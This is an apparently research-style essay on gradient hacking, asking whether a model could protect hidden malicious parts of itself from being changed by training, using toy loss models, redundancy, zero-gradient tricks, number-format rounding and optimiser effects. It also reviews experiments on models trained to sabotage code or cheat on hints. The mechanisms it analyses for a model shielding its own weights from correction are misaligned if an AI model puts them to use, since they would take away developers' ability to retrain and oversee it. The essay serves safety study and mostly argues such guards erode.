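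A commenter on *Gradient hacking* objected that the scheme did not involve a dedicated combining part, and illustrated this with a network that tells cats from dogs. One malicious part can make the network detect whiskers on a dog, and the other can make it detect a cat's eyes. Either error is enough to produce the wrong answer, and both parts interfere with machinery that the network needs for its ordinary work.

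This escapes the proof, because the two parts aren't supposed to agree on a value and pass it on. But the rest of the network still turns their combined interference into a loss. If either part alone can cause failure, that loss looks much like the one with two switches, even if no single component combines the interference.

A critic in the same thread imagined two outputs that are both 1 while the agent's original goal is intact, with the agent's reward equal to their product. Once both outputs fall to 0, the gradient cannot reach the parts that produced them. But the outputs must first pass through values between 1 and 0, where training can weaken those parts. Training can also change whatever implements the multiplication. The commenter answered that computers store activations with limited precision, so the parts could be designed never to output anything between 0.01 and 0.99. The protection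 would then come from a gap in the gradient, which a single part might use just as well.

### Shared inputs and shared plans

Ngo asked what would make the two parts act only at the same time, and expected training to change whatever it was. The commenter suggested that both could respond to the same activation. When that activation rose above a threshold, each part would cause failure by ruining a different calculation. Ngo replied that gradient descent would reduce the weights that produce the shared activation.

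The two-switch model supports Ngo. If a single activation sets both switches to the same level s, the loss is 1 − (1 − s)² and its slope is 2(1 − s). The slope is 1.8 at s = 0.1, nearly double the slope for one switch, and is still 0.2 at s = 0.9. Redundancy hides a weight only if the weight affects just one switch, and a weight that controls the common input affects both.

Separate inputs would avoid this particular weakness. But the two parts would still need to recognise the same condition, and they would share any earlier weight that contributes to both measurements. The critic in the *Gradient hacking* thread raised a similar difficulty for an agent that builds the parts on purpose. Both parts belong to one plan, so a change in the agent's motivation to carry it out affects both. The commenter meant only that neither part's output influences the other's while the network runs, which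 is a much weaker kind of independence.

It is also unclear how training would produce the duplicates. In the discussion of Ngo's post, someone pointed out that one of them looks useless unless a designer put it there. The commenter supposed that both had begun as general reasoning subnetworks, useful for the ordinary task. Another participant expected the rest of the network to pick whichever was slightly better and ignore the other. (The commenter did not claim that such mechanisms would appear at random, only that a powerful optimiser inside a huge network might construct them.)

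### Majority votes in unreliable machines

Engineers have used redundancy successfully against a similar regress. A machine can compare the results of several unreliable components, but the component that compares them may also fail. Von Neumann's lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956), showed that checking can still limit the error rate.

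His basic component was a majority organ, which receives three yes-or-no signals and outputs whichever answer at least two of them give. Suppose each input is wrong with probability η. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two inputs are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. The organ itself also malfunctions with probability ε and then gives the opposite answer. The output is therefore wrong with probability

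η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Feeding the outputs of such organs into further organs repeats the calculation. The error rate settles at a fixed point, where η* = η. One fixed point is η = ½, which makes the output useless. The useful one is

η₀ = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))),

which exists only if ε is less than 1/6. For small ε it is close to ε + 3ε².

Suppose each organ fails 8% of the time. An error rate of 30% then falls to 26% after one vote and 22% after two, and settles near 10.7%. If each organ fails 20% of the time, the same error rate rises to 33%, then 35%, and continues towards 50%. Below the threshold, the design doesn't need a perfect final checker, because every vote removes more errors than it adds.

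The fraction 1/6 applies to the most favourable arrangement, in which all three inputs to every organ should agree. Von Neumann's construction for making an arbitrary network reliable required ε to be below 0.73%, although he thought repeated voting could relax this limit. The construction also roughly tripled the number of organs with each step of the calculation, so a calculation with 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ organs. He therefore turned to another method, which carries each signal on a bundle of thousands of lines.

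The benefit of voting depends on the errors being independent. If three copies each fail 1% of the time independently, a perfect vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If they always fail together, the vote is wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single copy. Von Neumann's general bound, which allows for errors that occur together, is ε + 3η, where ε is the voter's error rate and η is each copy's. This is always greater than η, so it doesn't guarantee that voting helps.

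Copies of a guard don't fail independently under gradient descent, because the changes to them all come from the same loss, and identical copies in identical positions get identical updates. Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that a component's chance of failing, ε, was constant, since it might depend on the component's inputs or history. The dependence is much worse with gradient descent, because a change is more likely when it lowers the loss.

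In a smooth version of the majority vote, three copies that all output the same value f between 0 and 1 give a combined output of 3f² − 2f³. This has zero slope at 0 and 1, so the vote removes the gradient at those two values. Gao's proof allows this because it rules out only protection at every value. But suppose the loss equals the combined output, so that lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces the loss. If each copy starts at 0.999, all three reach one half after about 3.5 time units.

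Independent errors are more plausible when the base loss is flat and only random drift can change the copies, as in Hubinger's case of a model with perfect loss. Even then, the vote doesn't repair the weights. If two copies output 1 and the third has drifted to 0.4, the partial derivative for the drifted copy is zero, so nothing brings it back. The output remains correct until another copy drifts. Von Neumann's organs restore the signal each time it passes through them, but the vote leaves the drifted weights unchanged. Similarly, stored information decays in the unreliable computers of Gács (1986), so the machine must actively maintain it.

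### Guard networks in software

Software companies have used loops of guards against people who tamper with their programs. If a program uses a single instruction to decide whether a serial number is valid, someone can defeat the whole scheme by replacing that instruction. Chang and Atallah (2001) tried to avoid such weak points in *Protecting Software Code By Guards* by scattering many small pieces of checking code through a program.

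Some of Chang and Atallah's guards calculate a checksum, a number derived from a stretch of code, and compare it with a stored value. If the two differ, the guard can record the change or make the program crash later, when the cause will be hard to trace. Other guards replace damaged code with a clean copy. Chang and Atallah arranged guards in cycles, in which each protects the next, so that none is unprotected. An attacker has to disable every guard in the cycle at the same time.

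Chang and Atallah built a system that installs guards automatically in Windows programs, and used it to put 307 guards into one program. In tests on three other programs, the guards added less than 5% to the running time when each guard ran only once. They did not expect the protection to last forever, since a determined attacker could eventually rewrite the program from scratch. But a seller might need protection only long enough to sell a new product.

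Cycles of guards that check each other are hard to defeat because the attacker has to find the guards and understand how they depend on one another. *A graph game model for software tamper protection* (Dedic, Jakubowski and Venkatesan, 2007) models an attacker who walks through the program's flow graph, trying to learn what the protection has inserted. It estimates the difficulty of an attack by counting the steps of the walk.

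Attackers do not always have to defeat guards one by one. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2004) describes an attack that uses features of modern processors against checksum guards, including those in advanced systems such as Chang and Atallah's. The attack in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005) is generic and automated.

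Gradient descent does not need to find the guards either. Training normally changes every part of a network at once, so it can disable a whole cycle of guards together, which is hard for a person editing a program.

A checksum also has an advantage over a smooth guard, because a small edit to the code usually produces a clear mismatch. An attacker who wants to leave the checks running must update the stored checksums to match, including those that cover other guards. In the loop with a trainable reference, the slopes of the penalties keep c, d and r in step as they fall. The loop with a fixed reference survives because even a small, coordinated change to all its weights raises the loss.

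## Protection by a weak or missing gradient

A loop of guards works only if its references are constants, and an ordinary network has few ways to supply a constant where one is needed. Another approach leaves the guard's weights trainable but keeps the gradient from reaching them, or makes it too weak to change them much.

The penalty's gradient must still reach the guarded weights, so it has to pass through part of the guard and bypass only the weights that set the guard's reference and strength.

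### Ways to get a gradient of exactly zero

Several mechanisms can do this, most of them from *Obstacles to gradient hacking*.

| Mechanism | Does information pass forwards? | Could training produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | Yes, in full | No, designers have to add it |
| Staircase function | Yes, rounded to the nearest step | Roughly, but its own weights get gradients |
| ReLU that is off | No | Yes, often by accident |
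| Multiplication by zero | No | Yes, but the zero may not last |
| Discretised output | Yes, as a choice of word | Reinforcement learning already includes it |

A stop-gradient is useful on a side branch. In the one-guard model, with loss ½(w − 1)² + ½c²w², suppose another part of the network calculates c and a stop-gradient blocks the slope from reaching that part. The penalty still pulls on w, because the slope for w does not pass through the branch. So w settles at 0.1 and c stays at 3. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggests using stop-gradients similarly for the two functions that supply the malicious subnetwork's questions and targets.

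This design settles at a point where the true loss still has a slope of 0.03 with respect to c, so the point is not a local minimum. The stop-gradient makes the training software treat that slope as zero. The stability theorem doesn't apply, because the weights no longer follow the gradient of the loss. However, the designers have to put the stop-gradient in the right place, and they could just as easily freeze c. Nothing restores c if weight decay shrinks the weights that produce it, and later parts of the network can still learn to cancel the penalty.

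A staircase function outputs a rounded version of its input. Each step is flat, so no gradient passes back through it. Gao doubted that a network could easily learn a staircase and keep it, and a single step made from two ReLUs shows the difficulty. Suppose the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 3 the output is 3 − 2 = 1, and the function is flat because the two slopes cancel. But both units are on, so their outgoing weights, 1 and −1, still get gradients. If the correct output is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, one training step at a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights to 1.03 and −0.98. The part that was flat now has a slope of 0.05, so gradients reach whatever it was protecting.

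Multiplying a part's output by zero completely blocks gradients to that part, but Gao pointed out that it also makes the part useless during training. If the zero is a trainable weight, the first training step usually moves it away from zero, because the gradient with respect to that weight is proportional to the part's output.

A language model trained by reinforcement learning has discretised outputs, because it picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities and then reads that word as input. The word carries information forwards, but no gradient travels back through the choice, so a checker could write its verdict as a word for a later calculation to use. Reinforcement learning can still adjust the choice by making words more likely if they appeared in answers that scored well. Suppose the model chooses between two words with probabilities p and 1 − p. The average gradient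 on the log-odds is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999, so training still changes a nearly certain choice, but very slowly.

Some reinforcement learning methods can leave every weight without a gradient. GRPO, a common one, generates several answers to each question and compares each answer with the group's average. If all of them fail, none is better or worse than average, so the question produces no gradient. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports that the gradient fell to zero in runs that had collapsed until every answer was wrong. (Neither author is the Gao who wrote the posts on gradient hacking.) A guard that made every attempt fail would stop training from eroding it, but would also stop training from restoring the weights it guards.

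### Units with one flat region or several

A ReLU that outputs zero for an input also gets zero gradient from it, as *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) shows. The zero gradient protects units that are off, but they pass nothing on. Any part built from ReLUs needs units that are on to pass information, and training can change those.

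A unit with two flat regions avoids the dilemma. For example, a ReLU capped at 1 outputs 0 for low inputs and 1 for high ones, so it can pass on one bit with no slope at either value. A sigmoid comes close, with a slope of only about two billionths at an input of 20. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* suggests that someone could design an architecture around units with many flat regions, creating many stationary points where training might get stuck. Gao expected this to be a problem only in contrived architectures. A network of ordinary ReLUs would have to build such a unit from a cancellation like the one in the staircase, and training disrupts that cancellation.

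Even a capped unit can't protect the whole checker. If the checker's verdict passes through a flat region, the penalty sends no gradient back to the guarded weights, so the guard works no better than one that makes the network fail suddenly at a threshold. Flat units could shield the part that supplies the reference or the penalty's strength, but the comparison needs a gradient.

A checker could also treat being off as the sign that nothing has changed. Suppose the penalty is c × ReLU(w − 0.05). While w is below 0.05, the checker is off and c gets no gradient. The base loss pushes w up to 0.05, where the penalty's steeper slope stops it. This is the kinked guard with the penalty on only one side. At a learning rate of 0.01, c becomes too weak after about 90,000 steps, compared with 16,000 for the two-sided version, because only hops above 0.05 now reduce it.

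Dead neurons, which stay off for every input, are common in some language models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained models with a penalty that encourages neurons to stay off. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of neurons never turned on during a training step of about a million tokens. *Aurora* (2026) found many dead neurons in the early layers of an open model called Rnj-1, but fewer than 0.1% of neurons were dead in each layer after the tenth. More than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on every dataset tested. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and suggests this is because they use SiLU, which is smoother than ReLU and has a small but almost never zero slope for negative inputs.

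Real training can leave weights without a gradient, as happens in dead neurons, but those neurons contribute nothing to the output. They can also become active again if an earlier layer changes and their inputs turn positive. Developers can revive them deliberately, as *The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) did by substituting a smoother slope during the backward pass.

In theory, a zero gradient can protect an entire network, not only its dead neurons. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to rewrite any neural network at similar size, without changing its outputs, so that every loss has zero gradient. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1 and considers changes to one weight at a time. Such a change doesn't affect the output, so the loss stays exactly the same. Because the loss doesn't rise, nothing returns the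 weights to their old values after a disturbance. Training also can't improve any of the network's abilities while the gradient is zero. In practice, people who train networks with 0-or-1 units usually replace the true gradient with an artificial one, which would end the protection.

### Updates that round to nothing

Many language models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/64 apart, or about 0.0156. If a training step changes a weight of 3 by less than half of that, the computer rounds the result back to 3. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) explains that rounding to the nearest number erases every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and some updates up to 1/256.

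This stops the one-guard model from wearing away. When w is near 0.1, the slope on c is 0.03, so each step at a learning rate of 0.01 should lower c by 0.0003, but in bf16 c rounds back to 3 every time. The guarded weight can still move, because bf16 numbers just below 0.1 are only about 0.0005 apart. The guard lasts about 3,500 steps in exact arithmetic but indefinitely in bf16 under plain gradient descent, with a loss of about 0.45 and a nonzero gradient.

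Rounding therefore ends the regress even where the exact loss has no local minimum. It can also give more robust protection than a plateau, because it erases small random disturbances as well as small gradients. Weight decay of 0.01 per time unit would lower c by another 0.0003 per step, but the combined reduction is still too small to change c. Singh notes that rounding also erased weight decay in real training code.

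Rounding protects weights because they are large, regardless of their role in the network. A large enough weight stays fixed even without a guard, while a small one can still move freely. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't solve this problem. Multiplying its incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 may freeze the incoming ones, but it makes the outgoing ones so small that tiny updates change them a great deal, so training can still change what the neuron contributes.

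*Obstacles to gradient hacking* also suggests a trick with fp16, an older 16-bit format that cannot represent very small numbers. Training code for fp16 multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't become zero, and reduces the factor when any gradient gets too large. A network might produce huge gradients in one place to lower the factor, so that small gradients elsewhere become zero. This wouldn't work in bf16, which covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers and normally doesn't need the factor.

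### How often rounding stops weights from moving

The effect depends mainly on the learning rate. Adam's steps are usually no larger than about the learning rate, so Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, reasons that bf16 weights larger than 256 to 512 times the learning rate never move. In a language model with half a billion weights, 99% of the weights froze at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 90% at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 36–46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

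Singh tested models that control robots. In training runs that stored every trainable weight of one model in bf16, rounding erased 79–99% of the updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and at least 96% at 10⁻⁵. At the lower rate, the model succeeded in 0.1% of attempts at simulated tasks, compared with 49.3% for an otherwise identical model with 32-bit weights. The loss still fell during the bf16 runs, so it was a poor indicator of the problem. Of 12 public codebases for training such models, four had a default or documented recipe that trained full weight matrices stored in bf16.

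The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in 32-bit precision. The network calculates with bf16 weights, but training adds its updates to the master copy, where they accumulate. In the one-guard model, the master value of c falls by 0.0078 after about 26 steps, and the bf16 value then drops to the next lower value. The guard therefore weakens at nearly its normal speed. In Singh's runs, at most 0.2% of the weights in such a master copy stayed the same during a step.

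A guard might look unchanged from outside while its master weights were gradually degrading. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of bf16 weights stayed the same after each step of reinforcement learning, although about 99% of the gradients were non-zero. Gao and Gao found that only 0.4–0.5% of the bf16 weights changed per step in a 1.7-billion-weight model. As a result, the version generating answers was 50–150 steps behind the master copy.

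Many weights also look unchanged after a whole training run. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that 36–92% of weights had not changed after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that 70% or more were typically unchanged after reinforcement learning. However, it counted any change below a fixed threshold as no change, which *The Path Not Taken* describes as unreliable because the gap between adjacent bf16 numbers depends on their magnitude.

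Stochastic rounding avoids the problem without a master copy. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025) describes the method, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the exact value. In the one-guard model, an update of 0.0003 has about a 1.9% chance of lowering c by 0.0156, so c drops about once every 52 steps. On average, c falls as fast as it does in exact arithmetic, and the guard fails at about the same time.

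The method works well in real training. Ozkara and colleagues used it for models with up to 6.7 billion weights and got slightly better predictions than with a 32-bit master copy. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) also found that models with bf16 weights performed close to 32-bit ones when trained this way. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) recommends the method particularly near the end of training, when updates are much smaller than the weights and ordinary rounding can lose them.

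Stochastic rounding adds noise, however. In a simple simulation by Ozkara and colleagues, with a very low final learning rate, it took 7,700 steps on average to reach the minimum, compared with 4,600 in 32-bit precision. Gao and Gao also tested error feedback, which saves each rounding error and adds it to the next update, so that small updates build up until they change the stored number.

### Gradients that training makes too small

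Training code sometimes clips gradients to prevent sudden jumps, usually by limiting the length of the whole gradient, treated as a single vector. If the limit is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, no weight can move by more than 0.01 per step under plain gradient descent. Reducing a weight of 3,000 to zero would take at least 300,000 steps.

Clipping gives a guard no advantage over the weights it protects, because it shrinks every part of the gradient by the same factor. Under gradient flow, the weights follow the same path more slowly. A guard could slow the rest of training by creating a huge gradient somewhere, but that gradient would act on the weights that caused it. Developers could also notice if the same weights kept triggering the clipping limit.

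Clipping is often inactive. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), it acted on occasional spikes and left most gradients unchanged. *AdaGC* (2025) argues that a single fixed limit suits large models poorly, partly because gradients usually shrink during training, which makes the limit too loose. Its method limits the gradients of each group of weights according to their recent size. This can change the direction of a step as well as its length, so the argument about following the same path no longer applies.

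Badly conditioned regions, where the loss is much steeper in some directions than others, cause longer delays. The steep directions limit the learning rate, so training moves slowly along the shallow ones. In the chain of two smooth guards, the loss has a curvature of about 10 in w, so plain gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above about 0.2. Even at that rate, the chain's 22,000 time units would take about 110,000 steps. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* warns that such a region could look like a local minimum. Gao hoped researchers would find a way to detect these regions, or prove a limit on how slow training could become.

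Adam removes much of the delay, except when gradients are very small. It divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant called epsilon, often 10⁻⁸, so for gradients far below epsilon, the steps become proportional to the gradient again. This can matter in large models, since *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) cites gradient norms near 10⁻⁸ in models with 1.2 billion weights.

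The chain of three smooth guards falls below this limit. The gradient on its last strength starts at about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the first step is about 0.4% of the learning rate. Even so, at a learning rate of 0.01, the guard would fail in fewer than 20,000 steps, compared with about 1.8 trillion under plain gradient descent in exact arithmetic. A smaller epsilon would make it fail even sooner, and may do little harm to ordinary training. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reports similar results for every value tested from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* describes a version of Adam that needs no epsilon.

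Adam stops helping when its steps are too small for the number format. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it can't move a bf16 weight of 3 without a master copy or stochastic rounding, even if the gradient consistently points the same way.

Muon, another optimiser for language models, works on whole matrices of weights. It breaks a matrix's gradient into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) explains that Muon keeps the directions but discards the strengths. Weak directions therefore have relatively more influence than under gradient descent, as *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) notes. If the gradient that wears away a guard lies in one of these weak directions, Muon should wear the guard away faster.

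In practice, Muon equalises directions only partly, because it uses a quick approximation that leaves very weak directions weak (*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, 2026). *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update* (Shulgin, Laing and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon treats very small singular values much as gradient descent does. About a quarter of the singular values in one transformer's attention matrices were this small. A guard might therefore survive longer in those directions, although nobody appears to have tested this.

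### Cancellation and early stopping

Gradients from different examples can cancel. Suppose half the training examples push a guard's strength up and half push it down, each with a slope of 1. The average over the full dataset is zero, but a random batch of 32 examples rarely splits evenly. Its average is typically about 0.18 away from zero, so the strength keeps moving at random. The balance point is also an ordinary stationary point of the average loss, so it holds the guard in place only if it is a minimum. A guard can get an upward push only from examples where greater strength improves the output.

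Training may also end before the guard fails, and a falling learning rate makes this more likely. If the rate falls steadily to zero, a run covers half as many time units as it would at a constant rate. Gao suggested that developers might have to train until the weights settled, although this would waste computing power and make their models less competitive.

### How noise wears down a guard on a flat floor

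In Hubinger's case of a model with perfect loss, only the penalty ½c²w² is left in the one-guard model, and c is free to drift. Noise in w makes c drift downwards.

Suppose random disturbances of intensity s act on w alone, so that without the penalty they would add s to the variance of w per unit of time. The penalty pulls w back toward 0 with a stiffness of c², which keeps the average of w² at about s/(2c²). Whenever w is not 0, the penalty has a slope of cw² with respect to c, so c shrinks at an average rate of c × s/(2c²), or s/(2c). By the chain rule, c² falls at a rate of 2c × s/(2c), which equals s.

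If c starts at 3 and s is 0.01, the guard lasts about 3²/0.01 = 900 time units, or 90,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Doubling the starting value of c makes the guard last four times as long.

Noise from random batches behaves slightly differently, because it usually affects both weights. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) studied losses that depend on two weights only through their product, as this penalty does. They showed that batch noise makes c² − w² shrink exponentially, at a rate proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, whereas gradient flow keeps it constant. Since w stays near 0, c must shrink towards 0. In the one-guard model, batch noise reaches w through c, so it weakens as c falls. If its intensity on w starts at 0.01, c takes about 2,000 time units to fall from 3 to 1.

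This is a steady push rather than an aimless drift. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the result to many other flat directions, including some in attention and normalised layers. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, noise pushes the weights towards a single point along each such direction. That point depends on the noise and the weight decay, so it would match a guard's original position only by coincidence.

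The guard would receive no batch noise if the model fit every training example exactly, because no example would then produce a gradient. Ziyin and colleagues consider this case irrelevant for large language models, because there is far more training text than a model can fit exactly. Batch noise is also absent for weights behind a stop-gradient or a dead unit, because no gradient reaches them.

Weight decay adds to the effect of noise. With noise of intensity 0.01 on w and decay of 0.01 per time unit, c² falls at a rate of 0.01 + 0.02c². The guard then lasts about 150 time units, compared with 900 under noise alone.

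Noisy training tends to favour flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, over sharp ones. In the simple case of a guard on a flat floor, the curvature of the penalty in w is c², so a strong guard makes a steep-sided valley, and noise moves the weights along the floor to where the valley is wider and the guard is weaker. However, Ziyin and colleagues found that the same balancing of noise can make minima sharper in some networks.

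A strict local minimum resists this pressure. In the loop of two guards with a fixed reference of 3, noise of the same intensity on w pushes c down with an average slope of only about 0.0017, and the penalty on c balances this after c has fallen by about 0.0002. To escape, the weights would have to pass through c = 1.5, where the loss is about 5 higher. If the noise acts equally in all directions, the expected wait grows exponentially with the height of this barrier divided by s/2. Here the expected number of time units has more than 400 digits, whereas the single guard on its flat floor has an expected wait of 900 time units.

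## Guards made of the same machinery as the model's abilities

A loop of guards ends the regress only if something other than trainable weights fixes the values the loop compares. The training task can sometimes do this. If the network needs a certain weight to be near 3 for its ordinary work, the base loss pulls that weight back whenever it strays. The training data then also protects any guard whose strength depends on that weight, so that guard needs no further guard.

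This is the idea behind the shared-machinery argument, which dates from December 2021. Its proponent expected training to erase any guard that sits apart from the useful computation, but not one that comes from the model's general ability. A surgeon can cut out a brain tumour without disabling the patient, but can't cut out a disorder that comes from the basic structure of the brain. The argument has three premises:

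1. The model guards its weights with the same general ability that it uses for its ordinary task.
2. Training can't remove the guard without damaging that ability.
3. The damage costs more than the guard does, so every small step that weakens the guard raises the loss.

The argument also answers Ngo's worry that training could easily undo gradient hacking that has only just begun. If the guard needs only general ability, its machinery is already well established when the model first uses it to guard itself.

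### Why this still requires a minimum

A commenter replied that if such a tie held throughout training, any small change that harmed the model's objective would also raise the training loss, so the two gradients would never oppose each other. The model would then end up at a minimum or saddle of both the training loss and its own objective.

The commenter called this argument a rough sketch, and it has a gap. Suppose a model's objective is to make a weight x as large as possible, and the training loss is ½(x − 1)². Training that starts at x = 0 raises x to 1. Lowering x at any point on the way would harm the objective and raise the loss, but training stops at 1, where a larger x would still serve the objective better. The conclusion follows if any harm to the objective raises the training loss at a rate at least proportional to the harm, because the objective then has no slope wherever the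 loss has none.

The regress depends only on the weaker claim that tying a guard closely enough to the model's abilities puts the guard at a local minimum of the training loss. The argument's proponent accepted this claim. Shared machinery therefore protects the guard by creating a minimum, not by letting it survive away from one, which makes this design a convergent gradient hacker in Gao's terms.

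That limits which objectives the guard can protect. The commenter noted that many objectives, especially blatant ones, would be hard to tie to good performance in training. A model at such a minimum would be dangerous mainly on inputs the training data don't cover.

### Being able to fail and being disposed to fail

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training can't remove the guard without damaging the ability. To sabotage its answers reliably, a model has to be able to recognize a good answer and spoil it. It probably needs those skills for ordinary work too. But ordinary work doesn't require a disposition to spoil answers whenever the weights change, so training might remove that disposition and leave the skills intact.

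Ngo expected training to weaken the model's commitment to failing and to leave the model detecting fewer of the changes training makes. The first change would not affect the model's abilities, and the second would reduce them only if the ordinary task relied on the same kind of detection.

The single-guard model can show how much sharing a guard needs. Let its strength be 3d, where the 3 is an ability that the ordinary task holds fixed, and d is the disposition to use it for sabotage. The disposition starts at 1. Suppose that losing it also damages the model's other work, by an amount that depends on a constant m:

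L = ½(w − 1)² + ½(3d)²w² + ½m(1 − d)².

If m is 0, the disposition has no other use. Training removes it, and the guarded weight moves 95% of the way to 1 in about 7 time units, while the ability stays at 3. The results differ for larger m.

| Entanglement m | Final disposition d | Final guarded weight w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

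The change happens at an m of about 0.72. Above that, training settles at a strict local minimum with the guard still working. Between 0.72 and about 1, the network would have a lower loss with the disposition almost gone, but training would first have to raise the loss to get there. Beyond 1, the guard is part of the setting with the lowest loss.

The guard has to share a substantial part of its machinery with the model's abilities, but not all of it. At the threshold, losing the disposition completely would do about 0.36 of damage, 80% of the 0.45 the network would gain by being rid of the guard.

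The model also assumes that m is constant, which favors the argument. In a real network, useful work depends on the disposition through weights, and other weights might take over that work, just as a plain number could replace the sum of guarded weights in the earlier example. The argument holds only if every route to such a replacement increases the loss.

Ngo offered a counterpoint in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*. If an agent is intelligent and determined, many slightly different versions of it might agree that gradient hacking is a good idea and watch for changes to their thinking. Small changes to its motives would then have little effect on the policy.

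We can represent this by making the disposition depend on a motive z through the formula d = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z starting at 5. The disposition is then 0.993, and it is still 0.95 if z falls to 3. With m at 0, the guard now lasts about 1,600 time units instead of 7. Agreement among nearby versions makes the slope much gentler but doesn't change its direction, so it delays the guard's failure without preventing it. Adam would remove most of that delay.

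### Removing a disposition and keeping the ability

Experiments on language models mostly suggest that training can separate a guard from the model's abilities. The most relevant experiments involve models that fail on purpose. Jang and colleagues trained a model to write subtly faulty code whenever a certain line appeared in the task. Its code passed about 20% of the tests with that line present and about 65% without it.

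Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a smaller model raised performance with the trigger to match performance without it within about 100 steps, while performance without the trigger stayed stable. Reinforcement learning didn't work on the most strongly trained version because it rarely produced good answers to reward. Adding moderate random noise to the trained weights improved the code when the trigger was present and made it worse when the trigger was absent, so the disposition to underperform seems to have been more fragile than the ability to write good code.

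In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied cheating by training GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. After this training, a misleading hint changed the model's answer to the wrong option on 70.3% of the questions it got right without a hint, up from 26.1% before.

The most effective remedy tested was a form of reinforcement learning in which some attempts begin partway through a cheating answer, so the model learns to recover. It cut the figure to 2.0%. Accuracy without hints was 58.7%, slightly above the original model's 57.5%.

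Results on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, were less clear-cut. Ordinary reinforcement learning after a short round of supervised training reduced cheating to 1.3%, but accuracy fell to 40.8%, from 53.8% in the original model. The new method reduced cheating to 1.6%, with an accuracy of 49.7%. Much of the accuracy loss therefore came from how the cheating was removed, not from a necessary tie between cheating and competence.

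A failed run on the same model is better evidence for this. After reinforcement learning without the supervised round, the model cheated 74.8% of the time and its accuracy was only 25.1%. He et al. then trained it on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the hints. Cheating dropped to 5.2% and accuracy doubled to 50.8%.

Designers can also arrange the separation in advance. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a way to gather reward hacking (getting high scores by cheating on the task) into a removable set of add-on weights. On one set of programming problems, removing these weights reduced hacking from 39.6% to 9.9%, close to the base model's 11.5%, and slightly improved performance on the real task. *Persona cartography charting language model personality* reports that simple arithmetic can scale, invert and combine add-on weights for personality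 traits.

Some dispositions fade without anyone trying to remove them. According to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), models often refuse far fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on a specialised subject.

The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers had usually added the unwanted disposition themselves, by briefly training an already capable model on a narrow subject. *How does fine-tuning affect your model?* found in synthetic tasks that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow training biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject of the training.

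A disposition added this way may be unusually easy to remove, and Jang and colleagues called their success with supervised fine-tuning encouraging but expected. The guard in the shared-machinery argument would instead have developed alongside the model's abilities. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* raises a similar caveat, that a model's own aims might form before the stage of training at which most experiments intervene.

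### Signs that the two are entangled

The best evidence for entanglement comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of one 14-billion-parameter model. Training a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf found that even before any such training, the model's activations contained a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one.

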